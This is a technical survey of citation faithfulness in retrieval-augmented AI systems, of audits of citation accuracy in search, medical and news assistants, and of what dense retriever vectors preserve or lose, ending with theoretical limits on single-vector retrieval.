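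Abbas and colleagues tested Wallat and colleagues' first condition by adapting the name swaps of Longpre and colleagues. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. If the model still gave the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B.

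Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. Llama had the highest share, almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims based on the passages. Whether a claim has a citation therefore doesn't show whether it came from the passages or from memory.

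The measured rate of answering from memory depends heavily on how far the new value is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the rate was 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. The smaller changes probably give the better estimate, because a model that reads an absurd date and rejects it also counts as answering from memory. An early version of the procedure roughly doubled the measured rates because it left passage titles unedited, so some models could still read the true date there.

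In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave the false date from the passage but added a different date from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong. This helps a reader more than a bare citation does. It also makes the behavior of larger models harder to predict. Abbas and colleagues' trend suggests that models answer from memory more often as they grow, but in Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always followed a single false sentence.

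The researchers also tested whether four language models that check if a passage supports a claim could identify the claims made from memory. A useful checker should rate a claim from memory as less supported than one based on the passages. Given one of each, the main checker did so between 45% and 55% of the time, depending on which model had written the answers, which is no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is right for the Berlin example, where the cited passage agrees with the answer and would pass any test of agreement. But it doesn't fit their experiment, because the edits had removed the remembered value from every passage. The cited passages contradicted the answers, and a good checker should have detected that. Their result seems to show mainly that these checkers miss changed numbers.

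Removing a passage instead of editing it is a poor way to tell the two kinds of claims apart. Without the passage about the capital, the model can still get "Berlin" from another passage or from its weights, so its answer can stay the same whichever source it used before.

The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same claim. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters could produce the right value for 220 of the tested claims without any passages, but for 191 of those it switched to the false value when the passages contained it. Removing the passages would suggest that the model didn't need them, while editing them shows that they determined the answer. Both are reasonable meanings of "relied on", but the editing test is more relevant to an operator who wants to correct answers by correcting documents.

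### Search engines and research agents

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, the first large audit of commercial products, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured only whether the cited pages supported the answers. They put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023, and 34 trained raters compared the answers with the cited web pages. On average across the four engines, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

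| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

One answer cited a NASA page for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet. The page reported only that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. Because the page was real and on the right topic, someone who knew little about the telescope could easily have glanced at it and accepted the claim.

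Across the four products, citation precision and rated usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Raters found YouChat's answers the most useful, though it had the worst citations, and Bing Chat's the least useful, though its citations were the most precise. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Bing Chat stayed close to the wording of its sources, so its citations could be accurate even when the sources didn't address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution and cited them correctly.

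These products have since changed a lot, and some no longer exist. Newer audits often cover deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which the share of citations that support their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, made from 100 tasks people had given Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests the problem is solved.

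The same paper also checked whether the cited pages exist, which those benchmarks assume. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses were fabricated, so a benchmark that scores only the pages it can open will make citations look better than they are. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, no current benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage, to the reliability of the source.

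### Medical references

The best-known audit of citations in medicine is *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into single statements, downloads every cited page and uses GPT-4 to judge whether each page supports each statement. A statement counts as supported if any of the answer's sources supports it.

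That rule is generous, because the link beside a statement may lead to a different source from the one that supports it. Even so, across seven models and 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of answers weren't fully supported. GPT-4o with web search did relatively well, but about 30% of its individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

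*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three doctors. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. This makes the automatic figures credible. The doctors' disagreement also means that deciding whether a medical source supports a statement isn't straightforward, even for a doctor who reads it.

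In that earlier version, models without web access often invented their sources, and only 40–70% of the web addresses they gave led to a page. Newer models with web search make a different kind of mistake. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarizes a study in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology review articles and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

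Completely invented references made up only 0.6% of the errors. In 77% of the errors, the reference gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Comparing titles would catch this, but checking only that the link works would not. The study tested whether references were correctly identified, so its rates aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' rates of unsupported statements. A reference can lead to the right article and still not support the sentence, so the total share of citations that fail in either way is probably higher than these figures.

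CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes another audit, which tested the scientific references that five public chatbots gave in February 2025. The 50 questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. None of the chatbots produced a fully accurate reference list, according to PsyPost. The questions were designed to provoke errors, so the result is a poor guide to everyday use.

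### News

News publishers have another reason to care about citations, because a wrong one attributes an assistant's error to them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and others. Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

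The EBU (2025) found that 45% of all answers had at least one significant problem, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. This figure includes missing, misleading and incorrect attributions.

The average obscures large differences between the assistants. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If all four gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 17%.

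ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell within the year, from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the later study. The later study's overall rate was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers the part comparable with the BBC's first test.

All these audits grade the assistant's visible answers. Like Magesh and colleagues' legal study, they can show that a citation fails to support a statement, but none of them tested whether the assistant had relied on the pages it cited.

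### Do readers check?

The raters in these studies opened the sources because it was their task. We have little direct evidence on how often ordinary readers do so. Liu and colleagues warn that readers may not bother, since the answers sound confident and seem helpful. In their study, a trained rater needed about four minutes to judge one answer with citations, including two quick ratings of its style and usefulness. Someone who uses a chatbot to save a few minutes is unlikely to check every answer this way.

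Access seems to be a smaller obstacle to checking sources than effort, at least in medicine. Wu and colleagues found that only 3.4% of the working links from GPT-4 with web search led to sites with a paywall. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that readers may also lack the time, language or expertise to judge a source. It separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. A list of links often settles only the first question, and readers have to work out the other two after they have already received the answer.

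People who check citations may not check whether the sources support the answer. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with family doctors in the United States and the Netherlands. Some looked at the references to judge the sources' reliability and methods, which gave them a sense of security. One Dutch doctor preferred Perplexity because it displays its sources. Checking whether a source is reputable is a sensible first step and can expose a bad one, but it doesn't show whether the source contains the statement. About 30% of GPT-4o's medical statements were not supported by the sources cited for them.

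Citations may also make readers trust an answer more, even if they never open the sources. van Dort and Heuss point to earlier research in which explanations made people trust an AI system's output more, even when the explanations were misleading. A citation is a kind of explanation, so it probably has the same effect, but this evidence is indirect. Wallat and colleagues call for more research on how citations affect trust. If the effect is real, an unread citation can make a wrong answer more harmful, because readers trust the answer more without having checked it.

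But even an imperfect citation helps a reader who opens the link. In the 2023 audit, about three quarters of citations supported their sentences, and a reader who opened one of the others could have noticed that the support was missing. Without a source, the reader has to start a new search to check the answer. The citation doesn't have to be faithful to help. The passage about Berlin lets a reader confirm the answer even though the model could have answered without it.

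Software can also do part of the work. Shin and colleagues tested an automated check on 270 references that experts had already graded. It found 60 of the 62 problematic references and correctly cleared 98.6% of the sound ones. Such a check needs a reference to look up, so it can't assess an answer that cites none.

A citation also helps more when it points to a specific passage. Gao and colleagues had their systems cite 100-word passages, partly because people can verify these more easily than the whole web pages that Bing Chat cited. Readers can search a passage that short for the statement itself instead of relying on a familiar name at the top of the page.

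## What information does a passage lose when it becomes a vector?

A citation can name the right passage only if the retriever has fetched it, and the retriever ranks passages by vectors that people can't read. A DPR vector is about five times as large as the passage it represents, so it isn't literally a compressed version of the text, though such vectors are often described that way. It contains 768 numbers at four bytes each, or 3,072 bytes, while 100 words of English take up about 600 bytes. A lack of storage space therefore doesn't force DPR to lose information.

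With newer models that accept long inputs, the text can be much larger than its vector. EmbeddingGemma 2's vector has 768 numbers, as DPR's does, but a text of the model's full training length takes up about 36,000 bytes, about twelve times as much as the vector.

A single vector can hold a lot of text if someone optimizes it for storage. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes adjusting one vector until a language model that receives it writes out a chosen text. With Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this reproduced about 200 tokens without an error, while smaller models made mistakes. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports recovering 1,568 tokens from one vector. In these experiments, the vector doesn't have to supply all the information, because the language model can predict many of the words itself. A retriever instead computes each vector by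 reading the passage once, and its training rewards good ranking, whether or not anyone could rebuild the passage from the vector.

### Three ways to lose a fact

A passage's vector may not contain every fact in the passage. Suppose two passages are identical except that one says Sala Baker played Sauron and the other says he played Gandalf. If both had the same vector, no method could work out which passage the vector came from.

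A vector may also contain a fact in a form that is hard to extract. Suppose a passage contains a certain fact when exactly one of two numbers in its vector is positive. Passages with (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in those positions then contain the fact, and passages with (1, 1) or (−1, −1) don't. A neural network with several layers can learn this rule, but a weighted sum can't, because any weights that raise the total for (1, −1) lower it equally for (−1, 1). DPR's score is a weighted sum of the passage's numbers, with the question's numbers as the weights.

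Finally, a fact may be easy to extract from a vector and still barely affect the score. In the earlier toy example, the question had the vector (2, 0, 1) and the Baker passage had (1, 3, 2). A passage with the vector (1, −3, 2) would clearly differ from the Baker passage in the middle number, but both would score 4 because the question has a zero there.

When a passage's vector contains a fact that the score ignores, retraining the question encoder may be enough to make use of it. If the fact is missing from the vector, the operator has to change the passage encoder and encode the whole corpus again.

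### How much of the text can be recovered

The most direct way to show that a vector contains information is to recover that information from it. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct texts from their embeddings alone. For GTR-base, a Google retriever whose vectors have 768 numbers, as DPR's do, they recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. They also recovered 89% of the full names in short clinical notes. Failed recoveries were often close. For example, the invented patient name "Rhona Arntson" came back as "Rhona Arpson".

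Longer texts are much harder to recover. With an OpenAI embedding model, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly, but only 8% of texts that averaged 81 tokens. A DPR passage has roughly 130 tokens. On five collections with texts of about that length, the F1 score for word overlap between the original and the reconstruction ranged from 51.5 to 64.8 out of 100. Some of this overlap must come from words like "the", which almost any guess would include.

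Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results and confirmed that recovery is sensitive to length. They also recovered some passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture, so the vectors evidently contain some information about spelling as well as topics.

A good deal of text can also be recovered from the vectors of current commercial models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, recovered the key content of texts from the vectors of several embedding models, though not necessarily the exact words.

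A recovery rate is only a lower limit on what a vector contains. For GTR-base, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 11.1% of their general instructions, compared with the 92% that Morris and colleagues reported for the same retriever. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and searched less exhaustively for each one. The low rate for long texts may likewise reflect the recovery method as much as the vectors.

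When a short text can be reconstructed exactly from its vector, the vector must contain every name, number and "not" in the text. If a retriever still fails to distinguish two short sentences that differ in such a detail, the likely cause is how it scores them.

### Reading gender and occupation off a vector

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier can recover particular facts from a retriever's vectors, which they call extractability. They used Contriever, a Facebook retriever that starts from BERT and learns without any questions. It is trained to give similar vectors to chunks of the same document and dissimilar vectors to chunks of different documents.

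The starting point of training is partly random, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained 25 retrievers, which they call MultiContrievers, each from a different BERT model. Other researchers had trained these BERT models with different random starting weights and data orders. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team then used classifiers to predict a person's gender and occupation from the vector of a biography.

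The researchers used minimum-description-length probing, which measures how many bits one person would need to send all the labels to another person who already has the vectors. This measure reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the number of examples it needs. Accuracy alone would be a crude measure, because two sets of vectors might both allow 95% accuracy even if the classifier needs a hundred examples with one and a hundred thousand with the other.

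Without using the vectors, each of $n$ labels with $k$ possible values costs $\log_2 k$ bits. For 1,000 biographies labeled male or female, that makes 1,000 bits. The sender can do better by sending a first group of $m$ labels at full price and letting both people train the same classifier on them. Each later label then costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave the correct label. A label that it gave a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits, and one that it gave 0.1 costs 3.3. Both people retrain the classifier as more labels arrive. The total cost and the resulting measure of extractability are

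$$L_{\text{online}} = m \log_2 k - \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log_2 p_i \qquad\qquad \text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 k}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

If the 1,000 labels take 100 bits, the compression is 10. If both labels are equally common and the vectors don't help the classifier, it keeps giving each label a probability of 0.5, so the message takes 1,000 bits and the compression is 1.

Unequal labels raise this minimum. In one of the two datasets, made from Wikipedia, 85% of the people were men. A classifier that used only this percentage would reach a compression of about 1.6. The researchers relied mainly on the other dataset, a collection of web biographies in which 55% of the people were men and the labels were more accurate.

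Gender and occupation were easier to extract from the retrievers than from the BERT models the retrievers started from. The gain was 9–47% for gender and 19–38% for occupation, depending on the random start. The training method probably explains this. Two chunks of a biography usually concern a person of the same gender and occupation, so these facts help to match the chunks, while a birthday that appears in only one chunk doesn't.

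Gender remained much easier to extract than occupation, so a model might use it as a shortcut. If most mathematicians in the training text are men, the model could learn to recognize mathematicians partly by gender, and would then do worse on Mary Somerville. The gap between gender and occupation was smaller in the retrievers than in BERT, so the retrievers may be less prone to this, but the researchers didn't test that directly.

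Better extractability was not associated with better retrieval overall. The team tested the retrievers on 14 datasets from BEIR, a benchmark that covers tasks from question answering to fact-checking. On the two best-known datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the retrievers with more extractable gender or occupation information did no better than the others.

Most questions, however, don't depend on a person's gender. The researchers therefore picked out gendered questions from Natural Questions, such as "who was the first female prime minister of Finland", and compared them with neutral questions about people. Retrievers whose vectors made gender easier to extract did clearly better on the gendered questions, but there was no such relationship on the neutral ones.

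To find out whether the retrievers actually used this information, the researchers removed it. They found the directions in the vectors from which a linear classifier could read gender, and projected both the question and passage vectors so that those directions disappeared. If $W$ is the projection and $f$ the encoder, the new score is

$$s(d, q) = W f(q) \cdot W f(d)$$

Compression for gender fell to 1.4, so very little gender information remained. Performance on the gendered questions fell by five points on nDCG@10, which rewards relevant passages near the top of the first ten results, but didn't change on the neutral questions. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that the retrievers needed gender information only for the gendered questions.

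The retrievers also did better on questions about men than about women. Removing gender information lowered performance equally on both, so the researchers conclude that the gap comes from the corpus or the questions. For example, articles about women might be less informative, or the questions about women might be harder.

The random start had a surprisingly large effect. The 24 retrievers reached the same training loss, but their rankings changed drastically from one dataset to the next. One was the best on Natural Questions and the worst on a set of financial questions. The retriever with the best average came first on only one dataset, and the one with the second-best average came first on none. On three datasets, the best retrievers beat all four models in the comparison that were trained on labeled questions, including DPR. The researchers excluded one other retriever from these results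 because it behaved very strangely. A developer therefore can't tell from the training loss alone which questions a retriever will handle badly.

The study covers only one retriever design, two attributes and English text. Contriever was also trained without questions, so DPR's training may favor other facts. Most importantly, the study compares Contriever's vectors with BERT's rather than with the text, so a 47% gain over BERT doesn't measure how much of the biography either vector preserves.

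### Information that the score leaves unused

Other experiments suggest that the usual similarity scores miss much of what a model has computed. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) examines language models playing 30 characters. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation), a linear classifier using Llama's internal vectors scored 0.97 at telling the characters apart, while cosine similarity scored about 0.77. Restricting the comparison to 10 relevant directions out of 4,096 raised cosine similarity's score to 0.91. Retrievers compare vectors in the same way, but these are dialogue models, so the result is only an analogy.

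*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) applies a similar idea to negation. It leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the positions in the vector that best separate a sentence from its negation. This can work only if the vectors already encode the negation.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws the unused information from an earlier step, the vectors that retrievers compute for each token before combining them into one for the passage. Clavié and colleagues translated these token vectors into an artificial vocabulary of 32,768 features and ranked documents by those features with BM25. This method beat the ordinary score of both single-vector models they tested, without any retraining of the retrievers. Some of the advantage may come from details that are lost when the token vectors are combined, so the experiment doesn't show that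 the final vector still contains them.

### Rare names

DPR's confusion of Thoros of Myr with Thor Heyerdahl was part of a wider problem. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) turned 24 kinds of facts from the database Wikidata into plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top 20 passages retrieved by a version of DPR trained on Natural Questions.

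| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 kinds | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |

These questions are easy for a keyword search because the name is usually enough to find the right article. DPR did well on the people and things that Wikipedia links to most often but quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25 was much less sensitive to how common a name was. Training DPR on four question sets instead of one raised its average only to 56.7%.

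Sciavolino and colleagues then trained DPR further on birthplace questions about people whose names weren't in the test. Accuracy on these questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, almost as high as BM25's. Training only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, but training only the question encoder gave 45.4%, less than half of the improvement. The rest of the information was either missing from the original passage vectors or in a form that the dot product couldn't use. Before the extra training, the vectors of passages that answered birthplace questions were close together, which made it hard to pick out the right person.

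What a passage loses depends on the kind of fact. For questions about who created something, training the question encoder alone raised accuracy from 54.1% to 73.4%, close to the 78.0% from training the passage encoder alone. The stored vectors already contained most of the information needed to answer these questions, but DPR's original question encoder did not use it.

The extra training also had a cost. After DPR had learned to find birthplaces, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%.

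### Short, early and literal matches

A retriever may also prefer a passage for reasons unrelated to whether it answers the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), using documents in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For each test, they built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared the retrievers' scores on 250 questions.

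The retrievers preferred documents with these features:

- **The answer comes early.** A list of people named Won-yong scored higher for a question about Wonyong Sung when his entry came first.
- **The document is short.** A single sentence naming the series that the episode "Lost Verizon" belongs to beat the same sentence followed by a plot summary.
- **The name has the same spelling.** For "When was Seyhun born?", a text about "Seyhun" beat the same text about "Houshang Seyhoun".
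- **The name is repeated.** Extra sentences that mentioned the person raised the score even though they didn't help to answer the question.

Fayyaz and colleagues then paired documents that combined several of these features but lacked the answer with documents that contained it. In one pair, for a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the game's title and said that it had received mixed reviews. The second named Ubisoft as the publisher, but in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Dragon+, one of the strongest retrievers in the study, ranked the document with the answer higher in only 1.2% of such pairs. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model, did so in 8.0%.

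Few real documents look like the one about Nigeria, so we can't infer much about everyday searches from these percentages. But they show that a strong match with the name can affect the ranking far more than the presence of an answer. Compression into a single vector can't be the whole explanation, because ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token, preferred the document with the answer only 7.6% of the time.

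The preference for early text comes largely from training, as Yu, Han and Park (2026) found in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write questions that only one part could answer. They then trained eight different models on questions about the beginning, the middle, the end, or all three equally. All eight came to favor whichever part their training questions covered.

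Balanced training reduced the effect of position by 56–87%. ModernBERT-large, for example, scored 35% lower on its worst position than on its best after training on beginnings, but only 8% lower after balanced training. Ordinary training data is far from balanced, since news articles put the main points first and the relevant text in MS MARCO also tends to come early. The questions that Yu and colleagues generated also became unbalanced when they removed those that another part of the article might answer. This left about 336,000 questions about beginnings, 63,000 about middles and 83,000 about ends.

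Dilution is harder to fix with better training data. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated sentences weaken the relevant sentence's effect on the vector. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) reports evidence of this for long documents. With one model, Dream, encoding documents in chunks instead of as a whole raised the average score on a long-document benchmark from 63.4 to 81.9. The gains were largest when one small part of a long text mattered.

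### Negation, word order and numbers

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and retrievers give them very similar vectors. Jina AI reports that in its embedding model jina-embeddings-v3, a sentence about a woman who has dinner and then sees a movie has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with one that reverses the order. Such a high similarity can be appropriate, since both sentences are about the same evening, but it is a mistake when the question asks what she did first and the wrong sentence scores higher.

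Tests of negation check for this kind of mistake. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study, in which most retrieval models had ranked texts with negations no better than chance, and also tested newer models. The only models that did reasonably well across the tests were those that read the question and the text together, and large language models that reorder a list of results. Neither kind has to rely on a passage vector computed before the question is known.

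Developers could try to fix this by training on such pairs. Ralev, Baral and colleagues tried this at the database company Redis in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026). They trained four models on Natural Questions, once in the usual way and once with added negatives that changed a sentence's meaning by inserting a negation, swapping roles or reversing a spatial relation. The added negatives lowered general retrieval performance on other datasets, measured by nDCG@10, by 8–9% in the three smaller models and by 40% in the largest.

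The models did get better at recognizing negations and reversed spatial relations, but the improvement for swapped roles was less clear. Ralev and colleagues see a conflict between two goals. A good topic search has to place a sentence near other texts about the things it mentions. Under idealized assumptions, the vector of a text made of two parts $x_1$ and $x_2$ then comes close to the sum of their vectors, scaled to length 1:

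$$E(x_1 x_2) \approx \frac{E(x_1) + E(x_2)}{\lVert E(x_1) + E(x_2) \rVert}$$

A passage's vector keeps some information about word order, since Morris and colleagues recovered many short texts from their vectors with the words in the right order. They couldn't have done this if each vector were only a sum of word vectors, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same sum. But word order may affect the vector much less than topic does.

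The size of the trade-off is less certain. Ralev and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same training time, so the version with added negatives probably saw fewer ordinary examples. That could explain some of the decline. The models were also small, and the 40% drop comes from one of them.

Embedding models have similar trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two possible answers. For this question, one answer was that an investor named Alice owns a 20% stake, and the other was that she owns 5%. On average, the models scored the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

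A dot product could easily handle this task using one position in the vector whose value rises with the number in the text. A question with "over" would have a positive weight there, and a question with "under" a negative one. But the models did much better on "over" than on "under". This would happen if they tended to favor the larger number regardless of the question, though Deng and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

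The surrounding words also make a number harder to detect in the vector. Deng and colleagues wrote a sentence about a shareholder 1,000 times with a different number each time. The vectors of sentences with neighboring numbers were almost identical, and much more similar than the vectors of the numbers alone. Most models also did better when a question about stocks was reduced to "Which number is above 200?"

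Retrievers can return the wrong passage even when the question needs an exact match. In an example from *Dense X Retrieval* (2023), GTR retrieved a passage about Super Bowl 5 for a question about Super Bowl 50. Morris and colleagues recovered most short texts exactly from a GTR model's vectors, presumably including their numbers. So the difference between 5 and 50 may well have been in the vectors without affecting the score enough to prevent the error, although the passage was probably longer than the texts they recovered.

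### Whether current models repeat these failures

Newer retrievers build on much larger language models, which helps somewhat with numbers. In tests by Deng and colleagues, these retrievers averaged 56%, compared with 51% for models like BERT. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 70% when the numbers were single-digit percentages, but with four-digit numbers it got 52%, hardly better than guessing.

The preference for early text also persists in newer models. Yu and colleagues cite research that found it in Qwen3 Embedding. Their own results suggest that developers could remove much of it by balancing the training data.

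*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that dense retrievers also still have trouble with rare names. Developers often recommend retrieval because language models are least reliable on rare subjects, but retrieval will help least with those subjects if the retriever has trouble with them too.

*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that embeddings can miss a specific person or event in a text, so that even simple searches fail. *SURE or Not?* (Kong, Chen and colleagues) tested ten retrievers with 110 million to 8 billion parameters and found that they have difficulty detecting small differences in meaning. Increasing model size within this range evidently hasn't solved the problem.

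Larger models may even introduce a bias, because they encode more knowledge. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) finds that modern retrievers favor passages containing an answer they already associate with the question. If the question is which programming language is most popular, such a retriever may rank a passage with the familiar answer above one with a more recent answer. Retrieval is supposed to supply what the language model doesn't know, but this bias shifts the results toward what the retriever learned in training.

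## Is there a limit to what one vector per passage can retrieve?

Even if each vector captured its whole passage, a retriever might be unable to return certain passages together. The ranking depends on where the vectors lie relative to one another, and some arrangements make certain combinations of passages impossible to retrieve for any question.

### Three passages on a line

Suppose each vector is a single number, and passages a, b and c have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The dot product is then ordinary multiplication. A question with a positive number ranks c first and b second, while a question with a negative number ranks a first and b second. No question returns a and c as its top two, because b's score always lies between theirs.

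A second number per passage solves this. If it is the square of the first, the vectors for a, b and c are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The question vector (−4, 1) then gives them scores of −3, −4 and −3, so a and c rank above b. Spacing the three passage vectors evenly around a circle also works, because a question vector pointing midway between any two of them gives those two the highest scores.

With a fourth passage on the circle, some pairs again can't be retrieved as the top two. Call the passages a, b, c and d in order around the circle. The line from a to c crosses the line from b to d, so the score at the crossing point is a weighted average of a's and c's scores, and also of b's and d's. If a and c both outscored b and d, that point would have two different scores, which is impossible. So only neighbors can be the top two, which is four of the six possible pairs. With 46 passages,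 only 46 of the 1,035 pairs can be.

### What the theorems prove

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, represent the general problem as a table with a row for each question and a column for each passage. A cell contains 1 if the passage is relevant to the question and 0 if it isn't. They ask how many dimensions the vectors need for every question's relevant passages to rank above all the others.

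Their answer uses a quantity called sign rank. Replace every 1 in the table with a plus and every 0 with a minus. The sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which some set of question and passage vectors has dot products with exactly those signs. If $D$ is the number of dimensions that a correct ranking requires, then

$$\text{sign rank} - 1 \;\le\; D \;\le\; \text{sign rank}$$

The upper limit holds because scores that are positive for relevant passages and negative for the rest already rank the passages correctly. The lower limit is one less because a correct ranking need not have zero as the dividing score. Subtracting a suitable threshold from each question's scores corrects the signs and adds at most one dimension. If each pair of the passages a, b and c is the relevant set for one question, the sign rank is 2. The bound then allows one or two dimensions, and the example of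 the line shows that one is not enough.

Mathematicians know of tables with arbitrarily high sign rank. So for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some table of questions and passages that no set of vectors can reproduce, regardless of training. But Weller and colleagues can't tell in advance which kinds of real questions would produce such a table.

A table that contains every possible pair of passages looks like an obvious candidate, but it needs very few dimensions. The trick with squares extends to it. Number the passages $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and give each one the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. To retrieve passages $i$ and $j$, choose the question's four numbers so that, apart from a constant that is the same for every passage, the score is

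$$-(t-i)^2\,(t-j)^2$$

This is zero for passages $i$ and $j$ and negative for all the others. Four-dimensional vectors are therefore enough to retrieve any pair from a corpus of any size, including DPR's 21 million passages, and $2k$ dimensions are enough for any set of $k$ passages. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that the sign rank for all sets of $k$ passages depends only on $k$, which mathematicians had shown in 1985.

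The trick is useless in practice because it needs extreme precision. If $i$ and $j$ are the two passages just before the last one in DPR's corpus, they score 0 and the last passage scores −4. Computing these scores means adding terms as large as $10^{30}$, and an ordinary four-byte number keeps only about seven digits, too few to preserve a difference of 4.

The later version of the paper therefore requires a margin. All vectors have length 1, relevant passages must score at least $m$, and the others must score at most $-m$. To retrieve every set of $k$ passages from a corpus of $n$, the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

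$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/m)}$$

Retrieving every pair of passages in DPR's corpus with a margin of 0.1 requires at least 14 dimensions. Retrieving every set of 100 passages with a margin of 0.05, about the largest possible for sets of that size, requires at least roughly 430. DPR's 768 dimensions exceed both lower bounds but may still not be enough.

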